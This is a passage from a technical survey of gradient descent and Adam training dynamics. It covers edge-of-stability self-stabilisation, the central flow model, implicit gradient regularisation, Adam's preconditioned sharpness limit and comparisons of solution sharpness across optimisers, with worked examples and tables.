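Damian and colleagues compare the real run with projected gradient descent on this problem. Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint and has no loss gradient along u. They prove that the run stays close to this path, with a loss higher by about ½ · (2/η) · x² = x²/η, the height of the valley wall. The training loss can therefore spike repeatedly and still fall in the long run, because the loss on the constrained path falls steadily and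 the oscillation adds a bounded amount.

The theorem covers a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α). The length of a cycle scales the same way, so the guarantee lasts for roughly one cycle, not a whole training run. The theorem also assumes that progressive sharpening continues, that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold, and that the fourth derivatives of the loss are modest.

The experiments covered much longer stretches. Damian and colleagues trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer on a text dataset, all with squared error. Gradient descent stayed near the constrained path throughout training, while its distance from gradient flow grew at a steady rate. Some runs with logistic loss violated the assumption about fourth derivatives, and the predictions matched those runs only after the team generalised the equations.

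Two analyses from 2022 used third-order expansions in narrower settings. Arora, Li and Panigrahi studied normalised gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length, near the manifold of minimisers. Lyu and colleagues studied losses that do not change when all the weights are scaled by the same factor, as in networks with normalisation layers. They proved that gradient descent with weight decay and a small enough step lowers the sharpness measured after rescaling the weights to length 1. Damian and colleagues argue that self-stabilisation is the mechanism in that case too.

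### The central flow

Self-stabilisation is much harder to follow in detail once several eigenvalues reach 2/η, because the oscillations along different eigenvectors interact and often become chaotic. In their work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues therefore described the average path instead of the individual steps.

Write each point of the run as w + xu, where w is now the average of the weights over nearby steps. The average of x is zero, but the average of x² is not. Call it σ². Averaging the gradient expansion removes the xSu term and leaves

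average gradient = ∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)

The averaged weights then follow the differential equation

dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

with one unit of time per training step. This is gradient flow with an implicit curvature penalty of strength σ².

The value of σ² follows from the behaviour of the sharpness. By the chain rule, the sharpness changes at the rate ∇S · dw/dt = η(α − ½βσ²). At the edge of stability it hovers around 2/η, so its average rate of change is zero, and

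σ² = 2α/β

In the worked cycle σ² is 2, even though x² reaches about 14.6 at its peak. The average of x² over that cycle is also exactly 2, since the sharpness ends the cycle where it began. Inserting σ² into the flow gives

dw/dt = −η [∇L − (∇L · ∇S / ‖∇S‖²) ∇S]

The expression in brackets is the loss gradient with its component along ∇S removed. Suppose there are two weights, with −∇L = (3, 4) and ∇S = (0, 2). Gradient flow would move in the direction (3, 4) and raise the sharpness. Here α = 8, β = 4 and σ² = 4, so the penalty contributes (0, −4) and the weights move in the direction (3, 0). The loss still falls, but at a rate of 9η instead of the 25η of gradient flow. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in general, the loss never rises along the central flow and never falls faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point.

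With several eigenvalues at the threshold, a matrix Σ replaces σ². It describes the size and direction of the oscillations, and three conditions determine it:

- No eigenvalue of the Hessian may rise above 2/η.
- The weights oscillate only along eigenvectors whose eigenvalue equals 2/η.
- Σ must be a possible covariance matrix, so no direction can have a negative variance.

If every Hessian eigenvalue is below 2/η, the oscillation covariance Σ is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. The same happens when the sharpness is at 2/η but gradient flow would lower it, so the run can leave the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues apply the same averaging to adaptive optimisers, whose oscillations produce a similar penalty.

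### Two roles for the step size

The central flow separates two effects of η that are hard to tell apart in the original update. The factor η in front of the equation sets only how fast the weights move along their path. The constraint that sharpness stay at or below 2/η changes the path itself, because it limits which region of weight space the weights can enter. Doubling η doubles the speed and halves the highest sharpness allowed.

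Below the threshold only the speed matters, which is why runs with different step sizes follow the same path until they reach their limits.

Larger steps can still train faster, even though the constraint removes part of the gradient. In the two-weight example, the constraint cuts the rate of progress from 25η to 9η, so a step about 2.8 times as large makes up for the slowdown if the gradients stay the same. In a network with many thousands of weights, the constraint blocks only a few directions, and Damian and colleagues say this is why large steps speed up training despite the instability.

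The feedback may also explain why learning-rate warm-up, which starts with small steps and gradually enlarges them, helps training. Each increase in η lowers the threshold slightly below the current sharpness, and the resulting oscillation brings the sharpness down to the new threshold. A single large increase could leave the sharpness so far above the threshold that the run diverges before the sharpness can fall. Damian and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but did not test it directly.

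### How closely the flow follows real networks

Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow informally, so the evidence for it is experimental. They ran it alongside gradient descent on a convolutional network, a ResNet, a vision transformer, an LSTM, a sequence transformer and a Mamba model. The image models trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the others on sorting short lists of numbers. In most runs the central flow stayed close to gradient descent in weight space and predicted the smoothed training loss. Gradient flow moved steadily away from gradient descent once the run reached the edge of stability.

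The flow also predicted the variance of the oscillations. In the vision transformer, one eigenvalue reached the threshold near step 2,900 and another near step 3,600. Later, when three eigenvalues had reached it, the predicted variances matched the measured ones in all three directions. Matching the variances is a stronger test than matching the sharpness curve, because the flow keeps the sharpness at 2/η by construction.

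Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, independently tested the flow on three networks with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and squared error. Its error in tracking gradient descent grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold and doubled when a third did, but stayed more than ten times smaller than gradient flow's throughout.

They also compared it with their own rod flow, which averages only pairs of consecutive steps and so keeps the self-stabilisation cycles. Rod flow was three to four times more accurate than any other flow on two of the networks, while the central flow was slightly better on the vision transformer. Rod flow's oscillations, averaged over about 250 steps, nearly matched the central flow's Σ. The central flow therefore leaves out the cycles but keeps their average effect on the path.

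Berthier identified conditions under which this averaging should become exact. Suppose the loss is a steep valley plus a gentle slope of size ε that moves the weights along the valley. The oscillation then changes sign at every step, a self-stabilisation cycle takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and the drift takes on the order of 1/ε. If ε = 0.0001, that is roughly 100 steps for a cycle and 10,000 for the drift. As ε shrinks, the three time scales separate and the central flow describes the motion to leading order. The derivation is not a rigorous proof, and it assumes that the average path stays within the 2/η limit.

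That assumption can fail. When Berthier removed the small slope across the valley from his two-variable loss, x shrank almost to zero before the run reached the threshold. The sharpness then rose far past 2/η before any oscillation appeared, and the correction was so large that the run diverged. A tiny initial x has the same effect in the worked cycle, but to a lesser degree. Even a small gradient or some numerical noise across the valley should prevent such a divergence.

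On real networks, the central flow is less accurate in several situations:

- **Large steps.** The error grows with η. At very large steps gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training, which never happens to the central flow.
- **Kinks in the network.** The flow depends on third derivatives. When Cohen and colleagues changed an activation function gradually from the smooth GeLU to ReLU, the accuracy fell.
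- **Large spikes.** A very large jump during training can throw gradient descent off the predicted path.
- **Higher-order curvature.** The third-order expansion is sometimes too crude for the distance that the oscillation covers.

A steady oscillation between x and −x shows how the last failure arises. Each step moves the weights a distance 2x, so the gradient at x must be 2x/η. That gradient is also x times the average curvature between the centre and x, so the average curvature must be 2/η. If curvature increases away from the centre, it is below 2/η at the centre. The central flow sets the curvature at the centre to exactly 2/η, so it gets the wrong σ² and drifts away from the real run. Higher-order curvature and large spikes were both more common with cross-entropy loss than with squared error, and Cohen and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this.

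*Edge Flow* (2026) reports that the real sharpness can also settle somewhat above 2/η once several eigenvalues have reached the edge. The oscillations also do not die down as they do with a single eigenvalue. Berthier's explanation is that holding several eigenvalues at the threshold generally requires oscillation in several directions, but the weights can be displaced from their average position in only one direction at a time, so that direction has to keep changing.

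All these tests used small networks, because each step of the central flow requires k(k + 1)/2 third derivatives when k eigenvalues are at the threshold. They also used full batches. Cohen and colleagues did not cover momentum, which Regis and Chewi have since added.

### Implicit gradient regularisation

An earlier explanation of the bias toward flat minima does not involve instability. In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2020) argued that the finite step size alone steers gradient descent away from places where the loss has a large gradient. They used backward error analysis, a technique from numerical analysis that *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) describes as adding correction terms to a smooth flow until its path passes through the points that the discrete steps reach.

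For gradient descent, the first correction takes only a few lines. Suppose the flow is dw/ds = −(∇L + ηc), where c is the unknown correction and one training step takes time η. Expanding the flow to second order in η, one step changes the weights by

−η∇L − η²c + ½η²H∇L

Gradient descent changes them by −η∇L, so c must equal ½H∇L, which is the gradient of ¼‖∇L‖². Gradient descent therefore approximately follows gradient flow on the modified loss

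L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

According to *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023), the error left after one step is of order η³, compared with η² for plain gradient flow.

This penalty explains the force in the loss ½(1 − xy)² with weights x and y. With n = xy − 1, the penalty is (η/4)n²(x² + y²). A gradient descent step on the penalty alone multiplies the imbalance x² − y² by about 1 − η²n², the same factor as a gradient descent step on the loss.

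The approximation breaks down at the edge of stability. On a parabola with curvature S, each method multiplies the distance from the minimum by a fixed factor per step:

| ηS | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Gradient flow with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.135 | 0.018 |

With small steps, the penalty removes nearly all the error. At ηS = 2, gradient descent jumps from side to side of the minimum and the jumps don't shrink, while both flows move smoothly toward the minimum. Neither flow can represent this oscillation, so both omit its effect on the sharpness.

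Cohen and colleagues compared the two flows with gradient descent on a convolutional network at η = 0.01. Before the edge of stability, gradient flow already approximated gradient descent well, and adding the penalty improved the approximation. Once training reached the edge of stability, both flows moved far from gradient descent, while the central flow stayed close. In this experiment, most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow came from oscillation.

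Adding the penalty to the training loss explicitly is a different matter, because gradient descent still takes finite steps on the new loss. With a penalty of (τ/4)‖∇L‖², a step on the parabola multiplies x by 1 − ηS − ½ητS², and the stability threshold falls to

S = (√(1 + 4τ/η) − 1)/τ

For η = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, the penalty lowers the curvature limit from 200 to about 78, and the sharpness of the convolutional network did level off at about 78. Some studies found that penalising the gradient improves accuracy on new data. This could be evidence for Barrett and Dherin's account, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that the lower curvature limit may be responsible instead.

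### What kind of bias this is

In the central flow of plain gradient descent, the force toward flatter regions acts only when sharpness reaches 2/η. Below that threshold, the oscillation variance σ² is zero and nothing in the flow favours lower curvature. At the threshold, progressive sharpening continues, and σ² adjusts so that the force is just strong enough to cancel it.

In the central flow, cutting η partway through training raises the sharpness limit and sets σ² to zero, so sharpness climbs again, as it did in the 2021 experiments.

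Like the 2/η rule, the central flow does not distinguish between minima that satisfy the limit, because ∇L, α and σ² are all zero at each of them. Gradient regularisation still acts below the limit, but it had only a small effect on the convolutional network. For full-batch gradient descent on the networks in these tests, the bias toward flat minima is therefore mainly a limit on sharpness, and the reliable way to reach a flatter solution is to use a larger step.

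## How does Adam's per-coordinate scaling change the stability limit?

Adam also has a stability limit, but it applies to preconditioned sharpness, the curvature after the preconditioner has rescaled each weight. In full-batch Adam, preconditioned sharpness rises to this limit and stays there, much as raw sharpness does at 2/η in gradient descent. When gradient descent with a fixed step size becomes unstable, it can recover only by moving to a flatter region. Adam can also recover by taking shorter steps in steep directions, so its raw sharpness can keep rising.

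### Freezing the preconditioner

Gradient descent has a stability threshold of 2/η because every step on a quadratic loss applies the same matrix. Adam's step sizes depend on past gradients, which depend on past weights, so no fixed matrix describes its path. Cohen et al. (2022) therefore compared Adam over short stretches with "frozen Adam", a simpler algorithm that keeps the momentum but holds the preconditioner P at its current value.

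Frozen Adam is ordinary momentum in stretched coordinates. Without momentum, its update is w → w − ηP⁻¹∇L. Let z = P^½w, which multiplies each weight by the square root of its entry in P. As a function of z, the loss has gradient P^(−½)∇L, and multiplying the update by P^½ gives

z → z − ηP^(−½)∇L

This is plain gradient descent on the loss as a function of z. Its Hessian is P^(−½)HP^(−½), which has the same eigenvalues as P⁻¹H, so the run is stable when the preconditioned sharpness is below 2/η. The same change of variables works with momentum. Frozen Adam therefore has the threshold of averaged momentum:

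(2 + 2β1)/((1 − β1)η)

At β1 = 0.9, the limit on preconditioned sharpness is 38/η, or 38,000 at Adam's default step size of 0.001. The limit is large because the entries of P are gradient sizes, which are usually far below 1. If every entry of P were 0.001, a preconditioned sharpness of 38,000 would correspond to a raw sharpness of 38.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, hardly changes the limit. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold of (2/η − γ)(1 + β1)/(1 − β1) for decay strength γ. With γ = 0.1, the limit falls from 38,000 to about 37,998.

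The condition can also be written using the scaled preconditioner Q = P/η. Without momentum, it is H ⪯ 2Q, which means that uᵀHu ≤ 2uᵀQu for every direction u. When u changes a single weight, the curvature for that weight must be at most 2 divided by that weight's step size. Every weight must pass this test, but that does not guarantee the full condition, because u can also combine several weights.

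### How scaling admits a sharp minimum

The loss ½(1 − xy)² has a sharp minimum at (4, 0.25), where plain gradient descent with η = 0.5 diverges. The Hessian there has rows (0.0625, 1) and (1, 16). With P = diag(p₁, p₂), the determinant of P⁻¹H is zero, so its only nonzero eigenvalue equals its trace:

0.0625/p₁ + 16/p₂

This is the preconditioned sharpness, and without momentum the minimum is stable when it is below 2/η = 4. With p = (1, 1) it is 16.06, so the minimum is unstable. With p = (1, 5) it is 3.26, so the minimum is stable. The loss surface is the same in both cases, but the step size for y falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Starting from (4, 0.26), where the unscaled run diverged, the error xy − 1 now goes from 0.04 to −0.025 to 0.016 and keeps shrinking toward zero.

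RMSProp would produce this kind of scaling by itself. Near the minimum, the gradient is (0.25, 4) times the error, so the entries of √ν settle in the ratio 1 to 16. If r is the typical size of the error over recent steps, then P is roughly diag(0.25r, 4r) and the preconditioned sharpness is 4.25/r. At the flattest minimum, (1, 1), the same calculation gives 2/r. The raw sharpness of the two minima differs by a factor of eight, but for the same r their preconditioned sharpness differs by a factor of only about two, so adaptive scaling removes much of the flat minimum's stability advantage.

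Both values also grow without bound as r shrinks. When the errors die out, ν decays and the steps lengthen. Even the flattest minimum eventually becomes unstable, unless the small constant ε in P stops the growth first. An adaptive method therefore tends to return to its stability limit, even on a loss whose curvature never changes.

### Real Adam settles at the frozen threshold

Cohen and colleagues first tested frozen Adam. They took ν from the middle of an Adam run, held it fixed and trained the same fully connected network from scratch at several step sizes. The preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there. The raw sharpness mostly stopped rising at the same time, as it does for plain gradient descent.

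They then trained the network with real full-batch Adam on all of CIFAR-10, varying η, β1 and β2. In every run the preconditioned sharpness settled near the frozen threshold, even at β2 = 0.9, where the preconditioner changes quickly, so freezing it is a cruder approximation. They call this regime the adaptive edge of stability. It also appeared in a convolutional network and in Wide ResNets (residual networks with many channels per layer).

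Eight other adaptive methods (Adam with bias correction, AdamW, Adafactor, AMSGrad, Padam, Nadam, RMSProp and Adagrad) settled at or just above their own thresholds. The threshold depends on the momentum, not on how the preconditioner is computed. The entries of AMSGrad's preconditioner never decrease, and Padam uses a smaller power of ν than Adam, but both have Adam's limit of 38/η. Nadam uses Nesterov momentum, which lowers the limit to 13.57/η. RMSProp and Adagrad have no momentum, so their limit is 2/η.

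The type of momentum also affects what happens at the limit. With RMSProp, Adagrad and Nadam, the preconditioned sharpness hovered above the threshold. With heavy-ball momentum, which Adam uses, it oscillated around the threshold because crossing it quickly moved the weights into a flatter region. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suggest that heavy-ball momentum amplifies small violations of the limit more strongly. When the curvature is 10% above the limit, the oscillation eventually grows by a factor of 1.2 per step without momentum, 1.28 with Nesterov momentum and 1.77 with heavy-ball momentum.

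Very small step sizes are an exception. On a convolutional network with η of about 0.000002, the preconditioned sharpness stayed below the threshold. When Cohen and colleagues froze the preconditioner P at step 6,000, the preconditioned sharpness rose rapidly to the threshold, so the adaptation had been holding it down. They attribute this to momentum, which can produce large gradients even in a stable run. Those gradients keep raising P, which cancels the effect of progressive sharpening.

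### Mini-batches and warm-up

In mini-batch training, the frozen threshold becomes an approximate upper limit on the preconditioned sharpness. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet using Adam at three batch sizes. The preconditioned sharpness almost reached the full-batch threshold with the largest batch, but midway through training it was lower with smaller batches or larger step sizes.

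They also trained transformers to translate English into German, raising the step size linearly to 0.001 over 40,000 steps. The threshold 38/η fell during this warm-up, from 380,000 at step 4,000 to 38,000 at the end. With a batch size of 10,240, the preconditioned sharpness rose until it met the threshold, then fell with it. With a batch size of 1,024, it followed the same course slightly below the threshold. In a transformer variant known to be less stable, the preconditioned sharpness and the loss spiked late in the warm-up, and training failed.

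Kalra and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small GPT-style language model trained with AdamW. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warm-up, stayed at the threshold while the step size was constant, and rose again when the step size decayed. This suggests the step-size schedule controls preconditioned sharpness in language models too. The result doesn't show how raw sharpness changes, because P changes during the same schedule.

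### The cycle of instability and adaptation

The raw and preconditioned sharpness of full-batch Adam part ways once training reaches the adaptive edge. In Cohen and colleagues' fully connected network, the preconditioned sharpness levelled off while the raw sharpness continued to rise. They examined 200 consecutive steps at η = 0.00005 to find out why, and saw the same cycle repeat:

1. While the preconditioned sharpness is below 38/η, it rises along with the raw sharpness.
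2. When it crosses the threshold, the weights begin to oscillate with exponentially growing size, and the gradients grow with them.
3. The large gradients raise ν, and therefore P.
4. The larger P lowers the preconditioned sharpness until it is below the threshold again. The oscillation dies down, and the cycle restarts.

This cycle does not require the curvature of the loss to fall. The gradients grew almost entirely along the top four eigenvectors of the preconditioned Hessian, so the instability was confined to a few directions.

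In plain gradient descent, the oscillation has to grow until the cubic term of the loss pushes the weights toward lower sharpness. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) describes the growth of ν as a second way to relieve excess sharpness. When a single scale √ν applies to all the weights, RMSProp tolerates a raw sharpness of up to 2√ν/η, so doubling √ν doubles this limit and halves the effective step size. In the paper's RMSProp run, the preconditioned sharpness hovered at 2/η while both the raw sharpness and the norm of ν rose steadily.

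The average ν can do this because it does not oscillate with the weights. A gradient that alternates between +3 and −3 has an average near 0, but its square is 9 at every step, so the oscillation largely cancels in Adam's momentum and accumulates in its preconditioner.

At a step size several times larger, Cohen and colleagues saw the instability end differently. The preconditioned sharpness again rose to the threshold, and the gradients again grew explosively, but the raw sharpness then dropped together with the preconditioned sharpness, so the weights had moved to a region with lower curvature. They compare this to the catapult effect, in which gradient descent with too large a step size jumps out of a sharp region and settles in a flatter one. Adam can therefore behave like gradient descent at the edge of stability, but does not always do so.

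### Why small η and small β2 favour adaptation

Cohen and colleagues speculate that the outcome depends on how fast the preconditioner adapts relative to how fast the weights move. This fits their finding that runs with a small η or a small β2 ended at sharper solutions, and simple calculations support both parts of the idea.

With a larger β2, RMSProp's oscillations grow larger and for longer before its scaling limits them. Suppose it runs on the parabola ½x² with η = 2.2, starting from x = 1 and ν = 1 and ignoring ε. If ν stayed at 1, every step would multiply x by −1.2 and the run would diverge. But ν grows with x², and the oscillation stops growing once ν passes 1.21, which makes the effective step η/√ν smaller than 2. The size of x peaks at 1.48 after three steps with β2 = 0.9, and at 6.5 after fourteen steps with β2 = 0.999. On a neural network, the larger and longer oscillation gives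 the cubic term more opportunity to move the weights toward lower curvature before ν is large enough to stop the growth.

Once RMSProp's oscillation on ½λx² has settled, √ν equals the size of the gradient, λ|x|, so every step has length η. The weight then jumps between η/2 and −η/2, whatever the curvature λ. The cubic term's push toward lower curvature is proportional to x², so before division by √ν it is a hundred times weaker when η is ten times smaller. This holds only roughly in a network, where the sharpest direction involves many weights, but it suggests why training with small steps stays stable mostly through changes in ν. The push does not vanish, and a later section covers its effect over a whole run.

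*Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) proves that, in a settled oscillation, a damping function applied to Adam's rescaled direction has the same effect whatever the size of the oscillation, because dividing by √ν has already removed that size. In 24 full-batch runs of a ResNet-32, with damping on either the rescaled direction or the raw momentum, every run ended with a preconditioned sharpness between 0.91 and 1.00 times the threshold.

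A slow average of squared gradients can also cause large spikes in the loss. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, ran Adam on ½x² with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99. The loss fell steadily and ν decayed with the gradients until step 782, when η/√ν reached 38 and the run became unstable. The gradients began to grow, but they were so small compared with √ν that ν kept decaying for another 63 steps while the instability worsened. ν then rose and ended the spike. With β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5, ν followed the gradients closely, and the run settled into mild oscillations at its stability threshold.

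Bai and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in larger models. In a transformer with about 10 million weights, ν for some layers decayed at almost exactly the rate β2 before each of seven spikes. In a language model with 187 million weights, lowering β2 made spikes less frequent. Many recent language models already use β2 = 0.95 or lower. If Cohen and colleagues' hypothesis is right, lowering β2 also makes it easier for Adam to remain in sharp regions, because the preconditioner adapts faster.

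### Active curvature

The frozen argument predicts where Adam becomes unstable, but not why it keeps returning to that point. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, give a theory of the return. They argue that the quantity Adam regulates is the curvature along the direction in which the gradient points, and that preconditioned sharpness is an upper bound on it. With g for the gradient and c = (1 − β1)/(1 + β1), they define the active curvature as

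W = cη · (gᵀP⁻¹HP⁻¹g)/(gᵀP⁻¹g)

Multiplying by cη puts the stability threshold at 2 for any β1 and η. W is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of cηP⁻¹H, where each eigenvalue's weight is the share of the rescaled gradient that lies along its eigenvector. W equals cη times the preconditioned sharpness only when the whole gradient lies along the top eigenvectors.

Without momentum, the threshold of 2 has a direct meaning. A step changes the weights by −ηP⁻¹g, and on a quadratic loss this changes the loss by

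½η(gᵀP⁻¹g)(W − 2)

The loss therefore rises exactly when W exceeds 2. The formula also holds for other smooth losses if we replace H with a suitable average of the Hessian along the step.

In Fong and Yang's simplest case, the loss curves in only one direction, and each RMSProp step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − W. If W is below 2, the distance and the gradients shrink, so ν decays and W rises. If W is above 2, the opposite happens. Fong and Yang prove that W cannot stay below or above 2 by any fixed margin for more than a limited number of steps, as long as ε is small enough that W can exceed 2.

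With momentum, at Adam's default settings and with a small ε, W cannot remain below about 1.991. Above 2, the outcome depends on how momentum and position are related. When the two are suitably aligned, the oscillation grows and W falls back, but Fong and Yang also construct runs in which W stays above 2 while the weights move steadily toward the minimum. The proof requires β2 > β1². Without this condition, they find repeating four-step cycles in which W never reaches 2.

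The theorem for general losses covers only RMSProp. It shows that W, computed with the averaged Hessian, keeps returning to 2 from both sides, up to an error proportional to ε/η, but not that W stays close to 2 in between. It assumes that the Hessian is bounded, that the gradient grows without limit far from the origin, and that the Hessian has no zero eigenvalue at any stationary point. The loss ½(1 − xy)² fails all three conditions. Any network with a manifold of minimisers fails the last one, because the curvature along the manifold is zero. The mechanism is therefore well supported for neural networks but not yet proven.

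### When preconditioned sharpness misleads

Fong and Yang show with a two-weight example that preconditioned sharpness can stay far above its threshold without causing instability. The loss is quadratic with a diagonal Hessian. Its curvature is 1 for the first weight and Aε/(cη) for the second, where A is any number above 2. The second weight starts exactly at its minimum, so its gradient stays zero and it never moves. Its entry in ν decays toward zero, so its entry in P falls to ε and its rescaled curvature rises to A.

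With A = 10 and Adam's default settings, the second weight's curvature is only 0.0019, about 500 times smaller than the first's. Starting from ν = 1, the second weight's rescaled curvature passes the threshold after about 34,000 steps and approaches five times that value. This causes no instability because the second weight receives no gradient, so the optimiser never moves in that direction. For the same reason, the second weight doesn't affect active curvature.

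Networks can show a milder version of this gap. The table gives medians from late in full-batch training, scaled so that the threshold is 2. Fong and Yang trained GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million weights, on 64 fixed sequences.

| Network | β1 | Preconditioned sharpness | Active curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, η = 0.001 | 0 | 3.35 | 2.02 |
| Fully connected, η = 0.001 | 0.9 | 2.01 | 1.97 |
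| Fully connected, η = 0.01 | 0.9 | 5.07 | 1.97 |
| ResNet | 0 | 2.89 | 2.02 |
| ResNet | 0.9 | 2.02 | 1.96 |
| LSTM | 0.9 | 1.95 | 1.47 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0 | 2.76 | 2.14 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.9 | 1.91 | 1.82 |

At β1 = 0.9 and moderate step sizes, preconditioned sharpness and active curvature mostly agree, so the 2022 finding holds for Adam as people normally use it. Without momentum, or with a large step size, preconditioned sharpness rises well above the threshold while active curvature stays near 2. The LSTM is the exception, since its active curvature never settled at the threshold.

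Two other groups developed similar measures for practical reasons. Bai and colleagues found that a preconditioned sharpness above the threshold was not enough to predict a spike. In a small network trained with Adam, the preconditioned sharpness exceeded the threshold ten times but only seven spikes followed, each when the curvature along the gradient had also crossed the threshold. Kalra and colleagues increase the size of the current update until the loss goes up, then convert that critical size into a curvature. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives, so they could apply it to language models with 7 billion weights.

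### Gradients that reverse at every step

The theory also predicts that, for RMSProp on a quadratic loss, successive gradients should point in nearly opposite directions at the adaptive edge. After rescaling by P⁻¹, the inner product of one gradient with the next is (1 − W) times the squared length of the first, and this factor is −1 at W = 2.

Fong and Yang measured the cosine between successive full-batch gradients, which is −1 when the gradient exactly reverses. They trained a small fully connected network in sixteen settings, varying β1, β2, η, the activation function, the data and other details, and the median cosine was between −0.89 and −1.00 in every setting. The loss still fell because the weights oscillate around a point that moves slowly downhill. In longer runs on a wider network, the loss at the midpoint between successive weights was about two-thirds of the loss at the weights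 with β1 = 0.9, and about half with β1 = 0.

In GPT-2 medium, reversal depended on Adam's settings. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the median cosine was between −0.82 and −0.97 over successive stretches of training. With β2 = 0.95, which is closer to common practice for language models, it was between −0.01 and 0.12, and by the end only 2% of steps showed a clear reversal.

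## Do adaptive methods end at sharper solutions?

Adaptive methods often end at sharper solutions, but the result depends on what a comparison holds equal. Full-batch Adam ends at sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum when both train equally fast, but momentum with a small step size can end at a sharper solution than Adam with a large one. Comparisons also differ in weight decay, when they stop training and how they measure curvature, and some of these differences can reverse the result.

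### Adam's own settings

Cohen and colleagues (2022) used Adam to train a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.1 and measured the sharpness there. They varied η with β2 fixed at 0.999, and varied β2 with η fixed at 0.0001. Adam ended at sharper solutions when either η or β2 was small, both with full batches and with batches of 4,096 images.

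The trend with η resembles that of plain gradient descent, where a smaller step size raises the limit on sharpness. Adam's limit on preconditioned sharpness does not depend on β2, so the trend with β2 fits the hypothesis that faster adaptation lets Adam stay in sharper regions.

The settings that led to sharper solutions also led to higher test error. Cohen and colleagues measured test error on the same Wide ResNet when the training loss first fell below 0.05. They do not claim that sharpness caused the difference, since η and β2 could affect test error in other ways.

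### Adam and momentum at equal training speed

Comparing Adam and momentum at the same η isn't fair. Adam's η is roughly the distance each weight moves per step, whereas momentum moves each weight by η times its averaged gradient. For a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001, momentum at η = 0.1 and Adam at η = 0.0001 both take steps of 0.0001.

Cohen and colleagues therefore compared the sharpness of Adam's and momentum's solutions at equal training speed. They trained the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, using each method at a range of step sizes with β1 = 0.9. For each run they plotted the sharpness of the solution against the number of steps needed to reach it. With both methods, runs with smaller step sizes took more steps and ended at sharper solutions. At the same number of steps, Adam's solution was generally much sharper than momentum's.

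They do not claim that Adam always finds sharper solutions, because a slow momentum run can end sharper than a fast Adam run. If sharpness rises with training time for both methods, and Adam's is higher at any given time, then Adam must need fewer steps to reach any sharpness that both methods attain. On these networks, Adam with a larger step size could therefore find a solution as flat as momentum's and still finish sooner.

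Two theoretical papers from 2020 argued that SGD escapes sharp minima faster than Adam, but their argument relied on mini-batch noise and a different definition of sharpness. The gap also appears in full-batch training, which has no such noise, so noise is not necessary for it.

*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) instead compares Adam and SGD at the same step size. The paper takes a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tunes it on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. At η = 0.0001, Adam reached 99.3% validation accuracy and SGD only 73.3%. The SGD run also had much larger Hessian eigenvalues than the other runs, but this doesn't show that SGD finds sharper solutions, because the run had barely begun to train. Its weights had moved a distance of 0.48, compared with 39.5 for Adam.

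SGD with a better step size, 0.01, reached 99.1%. The main difference Jacobs and colleagues report between this run and Adam's is that Adam's solution had fewer negative eigenvalues, meaning fewer directions in which the loss curves downward, which is not a difference in sharpness as defined here. In similar experiments with a ResNet-18, the eigenvalues varied widely between random seeds, perhaps because each run began with a new random output layer.

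### Earlier reports

Wu, Ma and E suggested in 2018 that adaptive methods might end at sharper minima than gradient descent, but they tested only L-BFGS, a non-adaptive method that estimates curvature from past gradients. According to Cohen and colleagues, Granziol reported in 2020 that a VGG network trained with an adaptive optimiser ended about 40 times sharper than the same network trained with SGD. The optimiser or its settings must account for the difference, but we can't tell from this one ratio how much of it would remain at other step sizes.

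Chen, Hsieh and Gong reported in 2021 that vision transformers and MLP-Mixers trained with Adam ended at far sharper solutions than a ResNet trained with SGD. An MLP-Mixer is an image network made of fully connected layers, without convolutions or attention. The comparison is limited evidence about Adam because the architecture changed along with the optimiser, and some of the extra sharpness could come from the architecture.

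### Methods that use estimates of curvature

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SASSHA*, found very large gaps between SGD and three other methods that precondition the gradient. Sophia-H and AdaHessian divide each weight's step by a quantity based on an estimate of its curvature, and Shampoo uses matrices built from past gradients. The table gives the mean sharpness at the end of training:

| Optimiser | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
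|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 107 | 265 | 18 |
| Sophia-H | 3,606 | 22,797 | 3,419 |
| AdaHessian | 23,048 | 11,992 | 35,119 |
| Shampoo | 647,066 | 436,374 | 102,129 |

The preconditioned methods reached solutions between 34 and about 6,000 times sharper than SGD's, even though Shin and colleagues searched extensively for good settings for every optimiser. The exact ratios are unreliable because some results varied greatly between runs. For example, the standard deviation of AdaHessian's sharpness on the Wide ResNet was 46,936, larger than its mean. The results show that preconditioning can lead to very sharp solutions, but the table leaves out Adam, so we can't tell from it how sharp Adam's would be.

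### Results that depend on the measure
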